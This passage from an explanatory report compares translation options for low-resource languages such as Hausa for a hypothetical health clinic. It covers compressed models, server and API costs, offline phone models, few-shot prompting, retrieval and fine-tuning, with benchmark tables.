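| Vicomtech | Heavy pruning, retraining, 4-bit | 4.3 | 44.3 | 58.0 | 5,475 | $0.15 |
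| Tiny Titans | Low-rank, distillation, 4-bit | 5.0 | 24.3 | not entered | 877 | $0.93 |
| Pare4Bit | Newer Gemma 4 12B, 4-bit | 9.6 | 58.7 | 79.1 | 1,070 | $0.77 |

The 8-bit version is about half the size of the original, and the smallest 4-bit versions are about a quarter. Neither lost much quality by this measure. Several teams achieved part of the saving by removing the part of Gemma that processes images, and some also dropped tokens for scripts other than Latin, Arabic and Chinese, because these translations don't need them.

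A version trimmed in this way is a poor choice for a clinic that works in Amharic. The trimmed version of TahomaMT, for example, can still write a missing character byte by byte, but that takes more tokens. Hausa written in Latin letters would be less affected.

Severe pruning and factorization lowered scores far more. Vicomtech removed half the channels in one part of each layer, and even after retraining, its model scored 19 points below the original from English into Chinese. The SLICERS team removed eight layers and 30% of the neurons in that same part of the remaining layers, and its model lost 20 points. The low-rank system got less than half the original's score from Czech into German.

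Translation quality falls further as more of a model is pruned. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles pruned the experts in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to different degrees. The score for translation from English into Egyptian Arabic fell from 62 to 56.8 as the file shrank from 6.3 to 5.2 GiB. Quantizing a model without changing its structure is therefore the safer way to save the same amount of memory.

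Distillation worked much better when a team put more effort into it. The Latvian company Tilde reduced a 30-billion-parameter model to 15 billion and then to 8 billion, specialising it in Czech and German. The quantized 8-billion model is 5.3 GiB and scored 58, compared with 59.3 for the quantized 15-billion model and 56.3 for the full Gemma 3. Few organisations could train a model like this, but one may already exist for the language pair they need.

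Choosing a newer model can help more than compressing an old one. Pare4Bit's compressed version of Gemma 4 12B beat the uncompressed Gemma 3 in all three language pairs at well under half its size.

#### Speed depends on the software

Storing a model in fewer bits does not always make it faster. The organisers' own 8-bit version of Gemma, run with the common software library bitsandbytes, averaged 393 characters a second, about half the speed of the uncompressed model. On one Czech–German test that translated a single text at a time, it took 3.4 hours, while the fastest system took 83 seconds. TahomaMT had written its own software for running the model, while Athena used vLLM, which anyone can download.

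By the formula, the slow 8-bit version costs $2.09 per million characters and TahomaMT's costs $0.15, although both run on the same H100 and store the model at the same precision. The choice of software can therefore affect the cost more than a discount on the rent. These averages include loading time, which takes up a large share of a short test, so versions that load slowly would cost somewhat less per character on longer jobs.

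#### How far to trust the quality scores

WMT (2026) had planned to use an LLM judge as well, but the references for the test texts were not yet public when Gowda and colleagues wrote their paper, so they relied on metrics that need no reference. Such metrics can be badly wrong. COMET-Kiwi gave one of Vicomtech's pruned models 70.7 for Egyptian Arabic, nine points more than the uncompressed Gemma, while MetricX rated the pruned model slightly worse. COMET-Kiwi alone would therefore be weak evidence that quantization is nearly harmless, but MetricX scores broadly support that finding, as do Tencent's tests of Hy-MT3, which used references.

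Two of the four organisers work at Microsoft and two at the Italian research institute FBK, and both institutions entered systems. But the entries are complete programs, so other people could repeat the measurements.

The bigger gap for the clinic is that the languages tested all have a lot of text. In Tencent's tests, the smallest Hy-MT3 model lost twice as much quality from 4-bit storage on the newly added languages as on the older ones. Hausa translations could have a similar problem. Before settling on a 4-bit model, the clinic should also translate some leaflets with the 8-bit version and have a Hausa speaker compare the results.

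### North Small Translate and the price of a large model

Cohere's North Small Translate shows how expensive an open-weight model can be to run. Only 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters are active at a time, but all 218 billion have to fit in memory. Cohere's documentation suggests the hardware in the table below. The B200 is a newer Nvidia GPU with 180 gigabytes of memory, and it cost $9.52 an hour on 28 November. The monthly costs are based on that price and on $2.95 an hour for the H100.

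| Precision | H100s | Cost per month | B200s | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 2 | $4,248 | 1 | $6,854 |
| 8-bit | 4 | $8,496 | 2 | $13,709 |
| 16-bit | 8 | $16,992 | 4 | $27,418 |

Quantization matters much more for this model than for a 12-billion-parameter one because it cuts the server cost by three-quarters. Cohere's *Introducing North Small Translate* (2026) describes the quantized versions as nearly lossless.

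The model translates better than Gemma 4 31B and somewhat faster. In Cohere's tests, it generated 112 tokens a second with few simultaneous requests and 39 with many, compared with 81 and 30 for Gemma. But Gemma scored only about four points lower on the WMT26 texts, and it can run at 4 bits on a far cheaper machine.

Counting only the machines, running the model at 4 bits on two H100s costs the same as DeepL at 170 million characters a month. DeepL came within about two points of North Small Translate on the same texts, so an organisation would need a large volume of text or a strong reason to keep it in-house to justify the server.

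A company would also have to pay Cohere, because the free licence covers only research and non-commercial use. Command A+, the general model built on the same foundation, has the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Cohere's *command-a-plus-05-2026* (2026). It needs the same hardware and scored seven points lower.

Cohere estimates that North Small Translate costs $0.000676 for an average task of 661 tokens, or about $1 per million tokens. If the 661 tokens include both the source and the translation, a million characters of English would cost around $0.51, more than three times as much as with GPT-6 Luna. Cohere also offers the model free through its API, up to a limit on the number of requests. A small charity that translates between supported languages could therefore use the model without paying for the hardware to run it, which costs at least $4,000 a month. The clinic can't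 use the model because it doesn't support Hausa.

### A small translation model on an ordinary processor

The NLLB model that came close to GPT-5.4 on Hausa sentences has only 1.3 billion parameters and can run without a GPU. Nebius charges $0.015 an hour for each virtual processor and $0.0045 for each gigabyte of memory, according to TMTPost. A server with eight virtual processors and 16 gigabytes of memory therefore costs $0.19 an hour, or $138 a month, which matches Google's price for translating about 7 million characters a month.

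The model's speed is easy to estimate, because an ordinary processor also spends much of its time reading parameters from memory. At 8 bits, the model takes up 1.3 gigabytes. If the server can read 20 gigabytes a second, it can go through the whole model about 15 times a second, writing one token each time. At three characters per token, that is 45 characters a second, compared with 2,816 for Gemma on the H100.

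At that speed, translating the clinic's 200 leaflets would cost about $1.20 and take a little over six hours, so the job could run overnight. This estimate assumes the model translates one sentence at a time, and translating in batches would probably be faster. Real speeds depend heavily on the processor and the software, so timing a few leaflets first would give a better estimate.

At full load, the ordinary server costs about four times as much per character as the H100. But the clinic would never fill an H100, so the monthly cost matters more, and that is $138 for the ordinary server and $2,124 for the H100. At low volumes, the cheapest machine that finishes in time is usually the best choice.

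## Translation on a phone or laptop without a connection

A health worker in a village with no signal cannot reach a model on a server, however cheap the server is, so the model has to run on a phone or laptop. Several open-weight translation models are now small enough to do so. One family of these models covers Hausa, although its published scores come from its maker. Google Translate, which is proprietary, can also translate Hausa text offline. All of these options require a device that many people cannot afford.

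### How much memory a model needs

The size of a model depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits each one takes:

size in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 1.8 billion parameters takes up 3.6 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 0.9 GB at 4 bits. One with 4 billion takes up 8 GB at 16 bits and 2 GB at 4 bits.

These figures are minimums. *Hy-MT2-1.8B-MNN*, by the developer starsharp06sharp, lists a 4-bit version of Tencent's 1.8B model for a phone app at about 0.95 GB. Another 4-bit version, in *Hy MT2 1.8B StreamRevise GGUF*, takes up 1.07 GB on disk but needs about 1.4 GB of memory to run, or 2.1 GB on a computer without a graphics card, because the software must also hold the text and its intermediate results. Local Model Watch's *「Hy-MT3-1.8B-FP8」102言語対応の多言語翻訳モデル* (2026) recommends at least 4 GB of graphics memory for the 8-bit version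 of Tencent's newest small model, more than twice what the rule gives.

### Why the 1.25-bit model takes 440 MB

Tencent also offers Hy-MT2-1.8B at 1.25 bits per parameter. In this version, most parameters can only be −1, 0 or +1, and exactly one in every group of four is 0. The zero can be in any of four places and the other three parameters can have eight combinations of signs, so there are 32 possible groups. Encoding 32 possibilities takes five bits, or 1.25 bits for each of the four parameters.

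The rule gives 280 MB for this model, but *Hy-MT2* reports 440 MB. Most of the difference comes from the table that turns tokens into numbers. According to litert-community's *Hy-MT2-1.8B*, the vocabulary has 120,818 tokens, each represented by 2,048 numbers, so the table has about 247 million parameters. According to kuotient's *Hy-MT2-1.8B · 1.25-bit · MLX*, the table is stored in a 6-bit format that takes about 6.56 bits per parameter, including scaling factors. The other parameters take 1.31 bits each.

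- Vocabulary table: 247 million × 6.56 ÷ 8 = 203 MB
- Other parameters: 1,553 million × 1.31 ÷ 8 = 254 MB

The total is 457 MB, close to the 462 MB that kuotient gives for the whole file. Tencent's 440 MB is probably the same file measured in units of 1,048,576 bytes. Compressing the other parameters further would save little space, since the table alone takes up about 200 MB.

*Hy-MT2* gives quality scores for two less compressed versions, but not for the 1.25-bit version. The scores below are out of 100, and higher is better.

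| Version of Hy-MT2-1.8B | FLORES-200, with English | WMT25 | Translation with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 87.0 | 60.3 | 69.4 |
| 4-bit | 85.9 | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| 2-bit | 84.7 | 58.0 | 59.0 |

The 2-bit version loses a little over two points on ordinary translation and ten on texts that come with instructions. The 1.25-bit version stores even less information, so it probably loses at least as much. AngelSlim's *Hy-MT1.5 量化*, the documentation for Tencent's compression software, describes the loss from the same method as minimal, but it covers an earlier model and compares only translation between Chinese and other languages.

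### What developers have shown on small devices

Most of the evidence that these models run on small devices comes from demonstrations, which rarely include a speed.

| Model | Device | Languages | Published speed | What others can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo 3 Translate 0.8B | Phone in flight mode | 53 | Video only | Model |
| Hy-MT1.5-1.8B, 1.25-bit | Android phones with 8 or 16 GB of memory | 33 | Video only | Model and demonstration app |
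| Hy-MT2-1.8B, 1.25-bit | Apple A15, a phone chip from 2021 | 33 | 1.5 times that of the 4-bit Hy-MT1.5 | Model |
| Hy-MT2-1.8B, 1.25-bit | Computer with an Apple M2 Pro chip | 33 | 98 to 136 tokens a second | Model |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Raspberry Pi 5 | Several | None | Model, code and building plans |

The Japanese company Preferred Networks released PLaMo 3 Translate on 5 November 2026. Its video shows the smallest model translating English into Japanese on a phone at normal speed. PLaMo翻訳's *翻訳特化モデル「PLaMo 3 Translate」をオープンウェイトで公開しました* (2026) explains that this was a test set-up and that the company does not offer the model as a phone app. The company also reports that the model scored higher than TranslateGemma and Hy-MT2 models of similar size, on tests that included one of its own. GameBusiness.jp's *完全オフライン、無制限、53言語対応。「日本発の翻訳AI」無償公開から数日、ゲーマー向けツールも続々登場* (2026) reports that several other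 developers built offline translation tools for video games within days of the release.

Tencent's Android app is closer to a finished product. It can translate text, such as emails and chat messages, inside other apps, and it works offline after the first download. AngelSlim describes the 1.25-bit model as suitable for ordinary phones with limited memory, but the phones in its demonstrations had at least 8 GB.

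The speeds on the M2 Pro come from kuotient, who has no stated link to Tencent. At 98 tokens a second, the model would take about 13 seconds to write a 5,000-character leaflet, which is 1,250 tokens in a language with no token premium. In litert-community's test, the 8-bit version ran at only about 33 tokens a second on the processor of a newer Apple M4 Max. Some slowdown is to be expected because a larger model has to read more data for every token, but the software was also different.

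*Google built a portable AI translator that works offline* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a handheld translator that Google engineers built around a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. The user turns a knob to choose a language, holds down a button and speaks. The device shows the translation on a small screen and reads it aloud. Google published the code and the files for 3D-printing the case, so a technically skilled volunteer could build one. Gangwar does not report how long a translation takes.

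The E in E4B stands for "effective" parameters, which exclude some large tables, so the model takes up more than the 2 GB that the rule gives for 4 billion parameters. It also isn't clearly better than Hy-MT2-1.8B, a smaller specialised model. Tencent used GEMBA to score both, and E4B was three points higher on FLORES sentences in language pairs that include English but ten points lower on WMT25.

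### Tether's models for African languages

Hy-MT2 is of little use to the clinic at any size. Tencent's *Hy-MT2-7B* lists English, French, Portuguese and Arabic, but no language native to sub-Saharan Africa.

Tether, a company best known for its cryptocurrency, has released models that translate between English and 19 African languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá, Amharic, Somali and Wolof. In *No internet, no problem*, Udinmwen (2026) reported in September that the models were free and meant for phones and laptops.

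In *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM*, Gritta, Lambert and colleagues (2026) used a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB to translate a large amount of text, then trained small general models by Alibaba on the translations that scored best on three automatic metrics. They chose not to build on existing models specialised in African languages because the smallest of those has over 4 billion parameters and would probably cost the intended users too much to run.

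The table shows average FLORES-200 scores from *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM-4B*, QVAC's documentation for the model. The scores use SSA-COMET, a version of COMET for African languages, and are multiplied here by 100. The sizes come from the rule.

| Model | Size at 4 bits | Score at 16 bits | Score at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.4 GB | 59.4 | 58.9 |
| 2B | 1 GB | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| 4B | 2 GB | 61.4 | 61.4 |

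The largest model takes five times as much memory as the smallest and scores only 2.5 points higher at 4 bits, so it makes sense to try the 0.8B model first on a cheap phone.

Gritta and colleagues report that even this model beat TranslateGemma 27B, which is over 30 times its size. But they used SSA-COMET both to select the training data and to score the results, which can inflate the scores, so they included chrF++ as a check. In one experiment, selecting data with the three metrics instead of at random raised the SSA-COMET score by 4.3% but chrF++ by only 0.7%. They compared only open-weight systems, so it is unclear how the models would do against Google Translate or GPT-5.4.

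No human experts rated the translations, and averages over 19 languages and both directions could hide poor results from English into Hausa. QVAC warns that the models may invent, omit or mistranslate content. It advises against using them unsupervised for medical text and recommends that native speakers test them first. The documentation also doesn't state how fast the models run on a phone. For now, a health worker could test these models with a Hausa speaker but should not rely on them for dosages.

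### Larger models on a laptop

Laptops can hold larger models than phones, and an independent study has tested some of them. In *Translation Analytics for Freelancers II*, Balashov, VanHorn and colleagues (2026) looked for open models to suit translators whose clients forbid cloud services. They tested nine models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,143 English sentences from a guide to living with paralysis. The table shows some of the COMET scores, multiplied by 100.

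| System | Kind | German | Russian | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL (Baidu for Chinese) | Proprietary, online | 90.1 | 90.7 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Proprietary, online | 88.8 | 89.9 | 90.1 | 89.5 |
| TranslateGemma 27B, 4-bit | Open-weight, offline | 88.3 | 89.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B, 4-bit | Open-weight, offline | 88.9 | 89.1 | 89.6 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit | Open-weight, offline | 86.2 | 87.0 | 87.4 | 87.1 |
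| Promt 23 | Proprietary, offline | 87.9 | 88.9 | 85.3 | 86.5 |
| OPUS-CAT | Open-weight, offline | 86.3 | 85.0 | – | – |

The best offline models came within half a point of GPT-5.2 in every language and beat it in three, but scored about one point below the best online translation service. Mistral Small takes up an estimated 12 GB at 4 bits, compared with 16 GB for Llama at 16 bits, yet it scored higher in all four languages. Llama is also an older model, so having fewer parameters may not be the only reason it scored lower.

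Above 20 billion parameters, larger models did not reliably translate better. Two of the 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, scored below Llama in German and Russian.

The test machine was a workstation with a 24 GB graphics card, and Balashov and colleagues note that most freelancers don't have one. A laptop with enough memory should translate about as well, but usually more slowly. TranslateGemma needs at least 13.5 GB at 4 bits, which leaves too little memory for other programs on a 16 GB laptop. An 8 GB laptop could probably run a model of about 4 billion parameters, smaller than any in the study.

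Reasoning models are a poor choice on a laptop. On the workstation, they took about 9 to 17 seconds per sentence, compared with 1 to 2 seconds for models without reasoning. GPT-OSS 20B sometimes repeated its reasoning until it ran out of tokens, and at the most predictable setting it failed to translate 99 sentences across the four languages.

The study covers no African language. For Hausa, the fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB model from the AfriScience-MT tests is a better fit. At 8 bits it takes up 1.3 GB, which would fit on almost any laptop. The AfriNLLB models are even smaller and faster. According to Slator's *Academia and Big Tech Building the Core Infrastructure for African Language AI*, their developers report scores similar to or slightly better than those of the NLLB model they started from.

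### Single-pair models and proprietary apps

The smallest translation models handle only one pair of languages, often in one direction, so they don't have to divide their parameters among dozens. The Esperanto model that de Gibert and de Gibert trained has 61 million parameters, which take up 61 MB at 8 bits each, less than a seventh of the size of the 1.25-bit Hy-MT2. Firefox uses small single-pair models to translate web pages on the user's computer.

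A phone needs a separate model for each direction, so a clinic that only translates from English into Hausa needs just one. Translation from French into Hausa usually goes through English, so any mistake in the English carries over into the Hausa.

Google, Apple and Microsoft all have proprietary phone apps that can translate text without a connection once the user has downloaded the languages. Google said in 2018 that its offline files were 35 to 45 MB per language, and in January 2023 it added offline support for Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and about 30 other languages. Google's app is the easiest option for a health worker who needs offline Hausa today, since it requires no technical skill and little memory. But the clinic can't fine-tune the model on its own leaflets, and the offline translations may be worse than the online ones.

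The study by Balashov and colleagues also allows a small comparison of older offline programs. The proprietary Promt beat OPUS-CAT, which uses open models, by 1.7 points in German and 3.9 in Russian, but fell well behind the open language models in Japanese and Chinese. Knowing whether a program is open therefore doesn't help much in predicting how well it translates offline.

### Who can use an offline model

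In November 2025, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline. In low-income countries, 23% of people used the internet. The GSMA, which represents mobile operators, counted 3.4 billion people without mobile internet in its 2025 report, but only about 300 million of them lived outside the range of a mobile broadband network.

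Most people without mobile internet live within range of a signal but face other obstacles, such as the price of a phone or data, or not knowing how to use them. An offline model does little to solve these problems, and it needs a better phone than sending text to a server does. It most helps people who already have a smartphone and regularly work out of range, such as some health workers.

#### Memory

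Cheap Android phones often have 2 to 4 GB of memory, and the operating system takes up much of it. Tether's 0.8B model might fit on a 3 GB phone. Hy-MT2-1.8B at 4 bits needs 1.4 to 2.1 GB of memory while running, so it would barely fit, if at all. A model with 4 billion parameters realistically needs a phone with 6 or 8 GB.

#### Data

The price of mobile data varies widely between countries. At an assumed $2 per gigabyte, the 1.25-bit Hy-MT2 would cost $0.92 to download, a 2 GB model $4, and a 40 MB language file for an app $0.08.

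An offline model is unlikely to save money on data, because translating online uses so little. A leaflet and its translation come to about 10 kilobytes of text. Even if the app's other traffic raises that to 50 kilobytes, the 462 MB Hy-MT2 download uses as much data as translating more than 9,000 leaflets online. A clinic can spend less on data by downloading the model once over Wi-Fi and copying it to each phone from a memory card.

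#### Battery

A rough estimate suggests that battery life is a problem only for long sessions. If a cheap phone can read 10 gigabytes of memory a second, a half-gigabyte model can generate at most 20 tokens a second. With a token premium of 2.15, a leaflet in Hausa has about 2,700 tokens and takes a little over two minutes to generate at that speed. If the phone draws 5 watts, the translation uses about 1% of a typical 19-watt-hour battery. Translating continuously would empty the battery in just under four hours.

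#### Languages

Limited language coverage keeps more people from translating offline than battery limits do. Africa has over 2,000 languages, and Tether's models cover 19, which do not include Kanuri or Fongbe.

### Speech

Many people cannot read or write the language they speak best. To help them, a device has to recognise speech, translate it and read the result aloud. Each step may need its own model and memory, and the errors add up. If speech recognition and translation each get nine sentences in ten right, only about eight in ten will be right after both steps.

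Speech translation is also harder to get offline than text translation. Gangwar notes that most translation apps, including Google Translate, need a connection to translate speech. Google's Raspberry Pi device works without one, but it may not work well in Hausa. Tether's models are for text, so a developer would have to add speech recognition and a synthetic voice.

Choosing a speech recogniser for an African language has become somewhat easier. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* describes Simba, a benchmark for African speech built by a team at the University of British Columbia. Anyone can look up the results online.

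The clinic can avoid most of these problems for its leaflets because it knows the text in advance. It can translate them where there is a connection, have a Hausa speaker correct the translations, and record that person reading them aloud. A 5,000-character leaflet takes about six minutes to read aloud, which makes roughly 1 MB of compressed audio. All 200 recordings would take up about 200 MB, less than half the size of the 1.25-bit Hy-MT2, and would play on phones that cannot run any of these models. The health worker would then need an offline translator only for conversations and for texts that nobody had translated in advance.

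## Adapting a system to a low-resource language

An organisation that has some good translations into its language can use them to improve a system. The easiest way is to put them in the prompt. Software can also pick out the most relevant ones for each new sentence. With enough translations, it becomes worthwhile to train a model on them. The computing is cheap, at least for small models, but people's time costs far more, especially translators' time.

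### Examples in the prompt

General language models can learn from sample translations that the user puts before the text to be translated. This works with both proprietary and open models and takes little technical skill. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) gave each model up to 1,000 translated sample sentences and tested it on translation from English into ten languages with very little data, four of them from southern Nigeria.

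The table shows chrF++ scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the samples chosen for their similarity to each new sentence. The last column gives the estimated cost of 10,000 sentences with GPT-6 Luna, which is newer and cheaper.

| Examples | Efik | Oro | Tamazight | Average of ten languages | Cost of 10,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 28.7 | $0.39 |
| 5 | 33.5 | 28.6 | 32.0 | 36.7 | $0.79 |
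| 50 | 35.2 | 38.8 | 36.4 | 40.3 | $4.39 |
| 250 | 35.4 | 41.8 | 37.7 | 41.2 | $20.39 |
| 1,000 | 35.9 | 43.2 | 38.3 | 41.8 | $80.39 |

With 250 examples, Efik's score rose by only four points, while Oro's tripled. Most of the gain in Tamazight came from correcting the script. Without an example, Gemini wrote the language in Latin letters instead of Tifinagh, and a single example fixed this.

A system's score can rise without its translations becoming usable. Lu and colleagues had a native speaker of Oro rate several translations of one sentence. The speaker gave 0 out of 100 to the version made with ten examples, although it looked like Oro, and 60 to the one made with 250. A single sentence is weak evidence, but the model may have learned to imitate the spelling before it could convey the meaning.

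Open models also improved when given examples. Gemma 3 27B scored 19.8 on Efik without examples, 27 with ten and 28.4 with 25. A version fine-tuned on 1,012 sentence pairs scored 27.3 without examples, about the same as the original model with ten. Giving the fine-tuned version 250 examples raised its score to 30.1, still below the 33.5 that Gemini reached with five. Gemma and Llama sometimes failed completely with 500 or 1,000 examples, partly because the prompt became too long for them.

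The examples should resemble the text to be translated. In these tests, they came from the same collection as the test sentences, which probably helped. When Lu and colleagues used 250 Bible verses instead, Efik's score hardly changed, but Oro's fell from 41.8 to 24.6. Adding a dictionary to 25 examples helped less than adding 25 more examples, although the dictionaries available for these languages were small and incomplete.

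### What a longer prompt costs

The customer pays for the examples again with every request:

extra cost = requests × examples × tokens per example × input price

Suppose a sentence has 100 characters. The English takes about 25 tokens and the Hausa about 54, so one example takes roughly 80 tokens and 250 examples take 20,000. At GPT-6 Luna's price of $0.10 per million input tokens, the examples add $0.002 to the cost of translating each sentence, or $20 for the 10,000 sentences in the clinic's leaflets. Without the examples, translating all 10,000 would cost $0.39, including a short instruction with each sentence.

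The estimate is close to what the experiment cost. Lu and colleagues put the price of translating 997 sentences with 250 examples at $2 to $3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash at the discounted batch price. The same job cost up to $12 for Tamazight, whose script takes many more tokens, and about $46 for Efik with GPT-4.1 at the standard price. All their experiments cost more than $30,000 in total, mostly because of the longest prompts.

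The clinic could avoid most of this expense with caching, which cuts the added cost of 250 examples from $20 to about $2 if they stay the same in every request. Caching doesn't help with retrieved examples, because they change from sentence to sentence. In the tests, 50 retrieved examples scored about the same on average as 250 random ones, but the 250 would be cheaper with caching.

Translating a whole leaflet at a time would cost even less, about $0.69 in total, because the clinic would send the examples 200 times instead of 10,000. The study tested only single sentences, so the clinic would have to check whether the examples help as much with a whole leaflet.

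A fine-tuned model needs no examples in its prompt, so it becomes cheaper once the volume of translation is high enough. Training a small model can cost about $4 in machine time, as in the experiments described next, but a week of an engineer's time costs about $2,300 at the salary assumed earlier. Running the model on an ordinary server costs roughly $1.20 per million characters at full load.

The fine-tuned model becomes cheaper than the API after about 120 million characters if the clinic sends 250 uncached examples with each sentence, or after 1.9 billion if the examples are cached. If the clinic sends whole leaflets, the API is cheaper at any volume. Saving money is therefore rarely a good reason to fine-tune.

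### Retrieving similar past translations

Translation offices have long kept a translation memory, a database of sentences and their approved translations. For each new sentence, retrieval software finds the closest matches in the database and puts them in the prompt. A common method, BM25, ranks the stored sentences by the words they share with the new one, giving rare words more weight. Setting it up takes a programmer perhaps a day or two, and it works with any model that accepts examples.

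*BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Florida's entry in a WMT26 task on eleven north-eastern Indian languages, counting Manipuri twice because it has two scripts. The system gave Gemini 2.5 Flash up to 80 retrieved examples and up to 49 more from a separate set, with no fine-tuning. It had the best chrF++ score of all entries in 11 of 19 translation tasks.

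The number of stored sentences, which ranged from 899 for Karbi to 171,794 for Assamese, did not correlate significantly with the scores. Dhawan and colleagues conclude that the kind of text matters more than the amount. They left out about 29,000 machine-translated image captions for each of three languages, although similar captions had helped them in an earlier contest about images. They report no scores with the captions included, so their decision to omit them is weaker evidence than the Bible comparison.

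Gemini sometimes wrote something like Hindi when asked for Bodo, which shares Hindi's script. Stating explicitly in the prompt that the language was Bodo stopped this.

The trial scores were misleadingly high. From English into Bodo, the system scored 72.1 on the team's own development sentences and 48.2 on the official test. From Kokborok into English, the scores were 86.3 and 41.6. The development sentences came from the same collections as the examples, and some were nearly identical to them. When the team later removed near-duplicates, retrieval no longer helped in more than half of the tasks into English, though it still helped with translation into the Indian language.

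#### A very small translation memory

A clinic may have only a few hundred approved sentences. In *Multilingual Communication in the Asylum Context*, Moerman, Tezcan and Macken (2026) tested retrieval with 358 sentences from messages that Belgian asylum centres send to residents. They translated 423 other sentences from English into 14 languages.

They compared language models with ModernMT, a commercial system that finds similar sentences in the translation memory and briefly adjusts its own parameters to them before translating. The customer only has to upload the memory. The table shows chrF scores, with each language model given 15 retrieved examples.

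| System | All 14 languages | Georgian | Pashto | Somali | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernMT with memory | 66.6 | 79.9 | 66.8 | 58.2 | 34.3 |
| ModernMT without memory | 63.4 | 83.7 | 64.9 | 55.6 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 57.3 | 43.0 |
| TranslateGemma 27B | 62.1 | 61.7 | 57.1 | 54.5 | 30.0 |

ModernMT has the highest average, but without Georgian its lead shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.2. Gemini beats it in six languages, though in three of them by less than 0.3 points. Gemini's lead in Tigrinya is large, but bilingual experts had earlier judged ModernMT's Tigrinya too poor to use, and nobody has yet checked whether Gemini's is good enough.

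The memory helps more clearly. TranslateGemma averaged 55.8 without examples, 59.1 with 15 random examples and 62.1 with 15 retrieved from it. For Tigrinya, retrieval raised the model's score from 14 to 30. An asylum centre that cannot send residents' details to an outside company could therefore run this open model itself and use retrieval to recover part of the difference in quality.

Most of the improvement came from the first five examples, and TranslateGemma 27B did best with 12. Moerman and colleagues point to similar results in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), which extended prompts to a million tokens for Javanese and Sundanese. The gains levelled off early, and very long prompts sometimes made the translations worse. Lu and colleagues saw gains continue further as examples were added, perhaps because they used stronger models and languages that the models had learned less well.

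### Fine-tuning on translated sentences

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it usually requires an open-weight model, although Google sells custom versions of its service. Fine-tuning also requires someone who can prepare data and run training software. The 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB model that came close to GPT-5.4 in Hausa was fine-tuned on fewer than 6,000 new sentences, but it already supported the language.

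Fine-tuning can also add a language that a model doesn't support. Neither NLLB-200 nor Google Translate includes Nheengatu, a language of the Brazilian Amazon with 6,000 to 10,000 speakers. For *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026) collected 13,025 Nheengatu-Portuguese sentence pairs, including 2,031 from an official translation of Brazil's constitution. They added a label for Nheengatu to NLLB, copied the label's starting values from those for Guarani, a related language, and trained the model to translate in both directions.

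A run with the 600-million-parameter version took about 1.3 hours on one GPU. At $2.95 an hour, the late-November price of an H100, the run would cost about $4.

Quality depended heavily on the kind of text. Translating from Portuguese into Nheengatu, the final 1.3-billion-parameter models scored about 64 chrF++ on dictionary examples, 45 to 47 on conversation and 32 to 33 on articles of the constitution absent from the training data. The dictionary score is somewhat inflated because some test items overlap with the training data.

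An earlier version trained only on written text scored 23 on conversation. After the team added 3,408 pairs, a third of them transcribed speech, the score rose to 47, while scores on written text changed by less than a point. Doubling the size of the model did not help with conversation or legal text in Nheengatu. A project like this would probably gain more from collecting the kind of text it needs than from renting a bigger machine.

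Specialised terms remained a problem. Training with a 904-entry glossary, and supplying the matching entries with each sentence, raised the share of known legal terms that appeared in the output from 51.5% to 66.2%. Forcing the terms into the output raised it to as much as 83.3%, but the model got stuck repeating itself in 6% to 8% of sentences, up from fewer than 2%. A clinic that forces drug names into its leaflets would have to check for this repetition separately, because it barely lowers the chrF++ score.

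With more data, even a model not previously trained on a language can learn to translate from it. In *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English*, Vashai and Maiti (2026) trained ByT5, a model with 1.2 billion parameters that processes text as bytes instead of tokens, on about 38,000 Tangkhul–English pairs. Up to 200,000 people speak Tangkhul, mostly in north-eastern India. The training ran on Colab, Google's rented notebook service. The model scored 58.1 chrF++ into English, compared with 30.2 for a smaller model that uses tokens.

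Most of the pairs are Bible verses, and the test verses are a random selection from the same text. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would translate a patient leaflet. The study also did not test translation into Tangkhul.

### Distillation when translations are scarce

Many languages have far more untranslated text than translated text. In distillation, the stronger model, called the teacher, can translate the untranslated text into English to make training pairs. When the small model is trained to translate from English, its input is the machine translation and its target output is the original text.

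Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are Small Language Models the Silver Bullet to Low-Resource Languages Machine Translation?*, first tested how well small models translate about 200 languages into English. They then trained two of the models on Luxembourgish, using about 621,000 news and dictionary texts. The best results came from using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, aided by a dictionary, as the teacher.

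The table shows scores from English into Luxembourgish. They use spBLEU, a version of BLEU that compares tokens instead of words.

| Model | Training | News | FLORES-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Low-rank adapter | 13.3 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Full fine-tuning | 42.2 | 23.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Low-rank adapter | 13.3 | 9.2 |
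| Gemma 2 2B | Full fine-tuning | 44.1 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 24.4 | 22.6 |
| NLLB 3.3B | None | 20.0 | 31.1 |

The small models improved greatly and slightly outscored a general 70-billion-parameter model on FLORES. Their news scores overstate the gains, because ChatGPT wrote the reference translations and the small models had learned from another OpenAI model. On FLORES, where people wrote the references, NLLB scored highest, with no extra training. Anyone planning a distillation project should first check whether a model that already supports the language is good enough.

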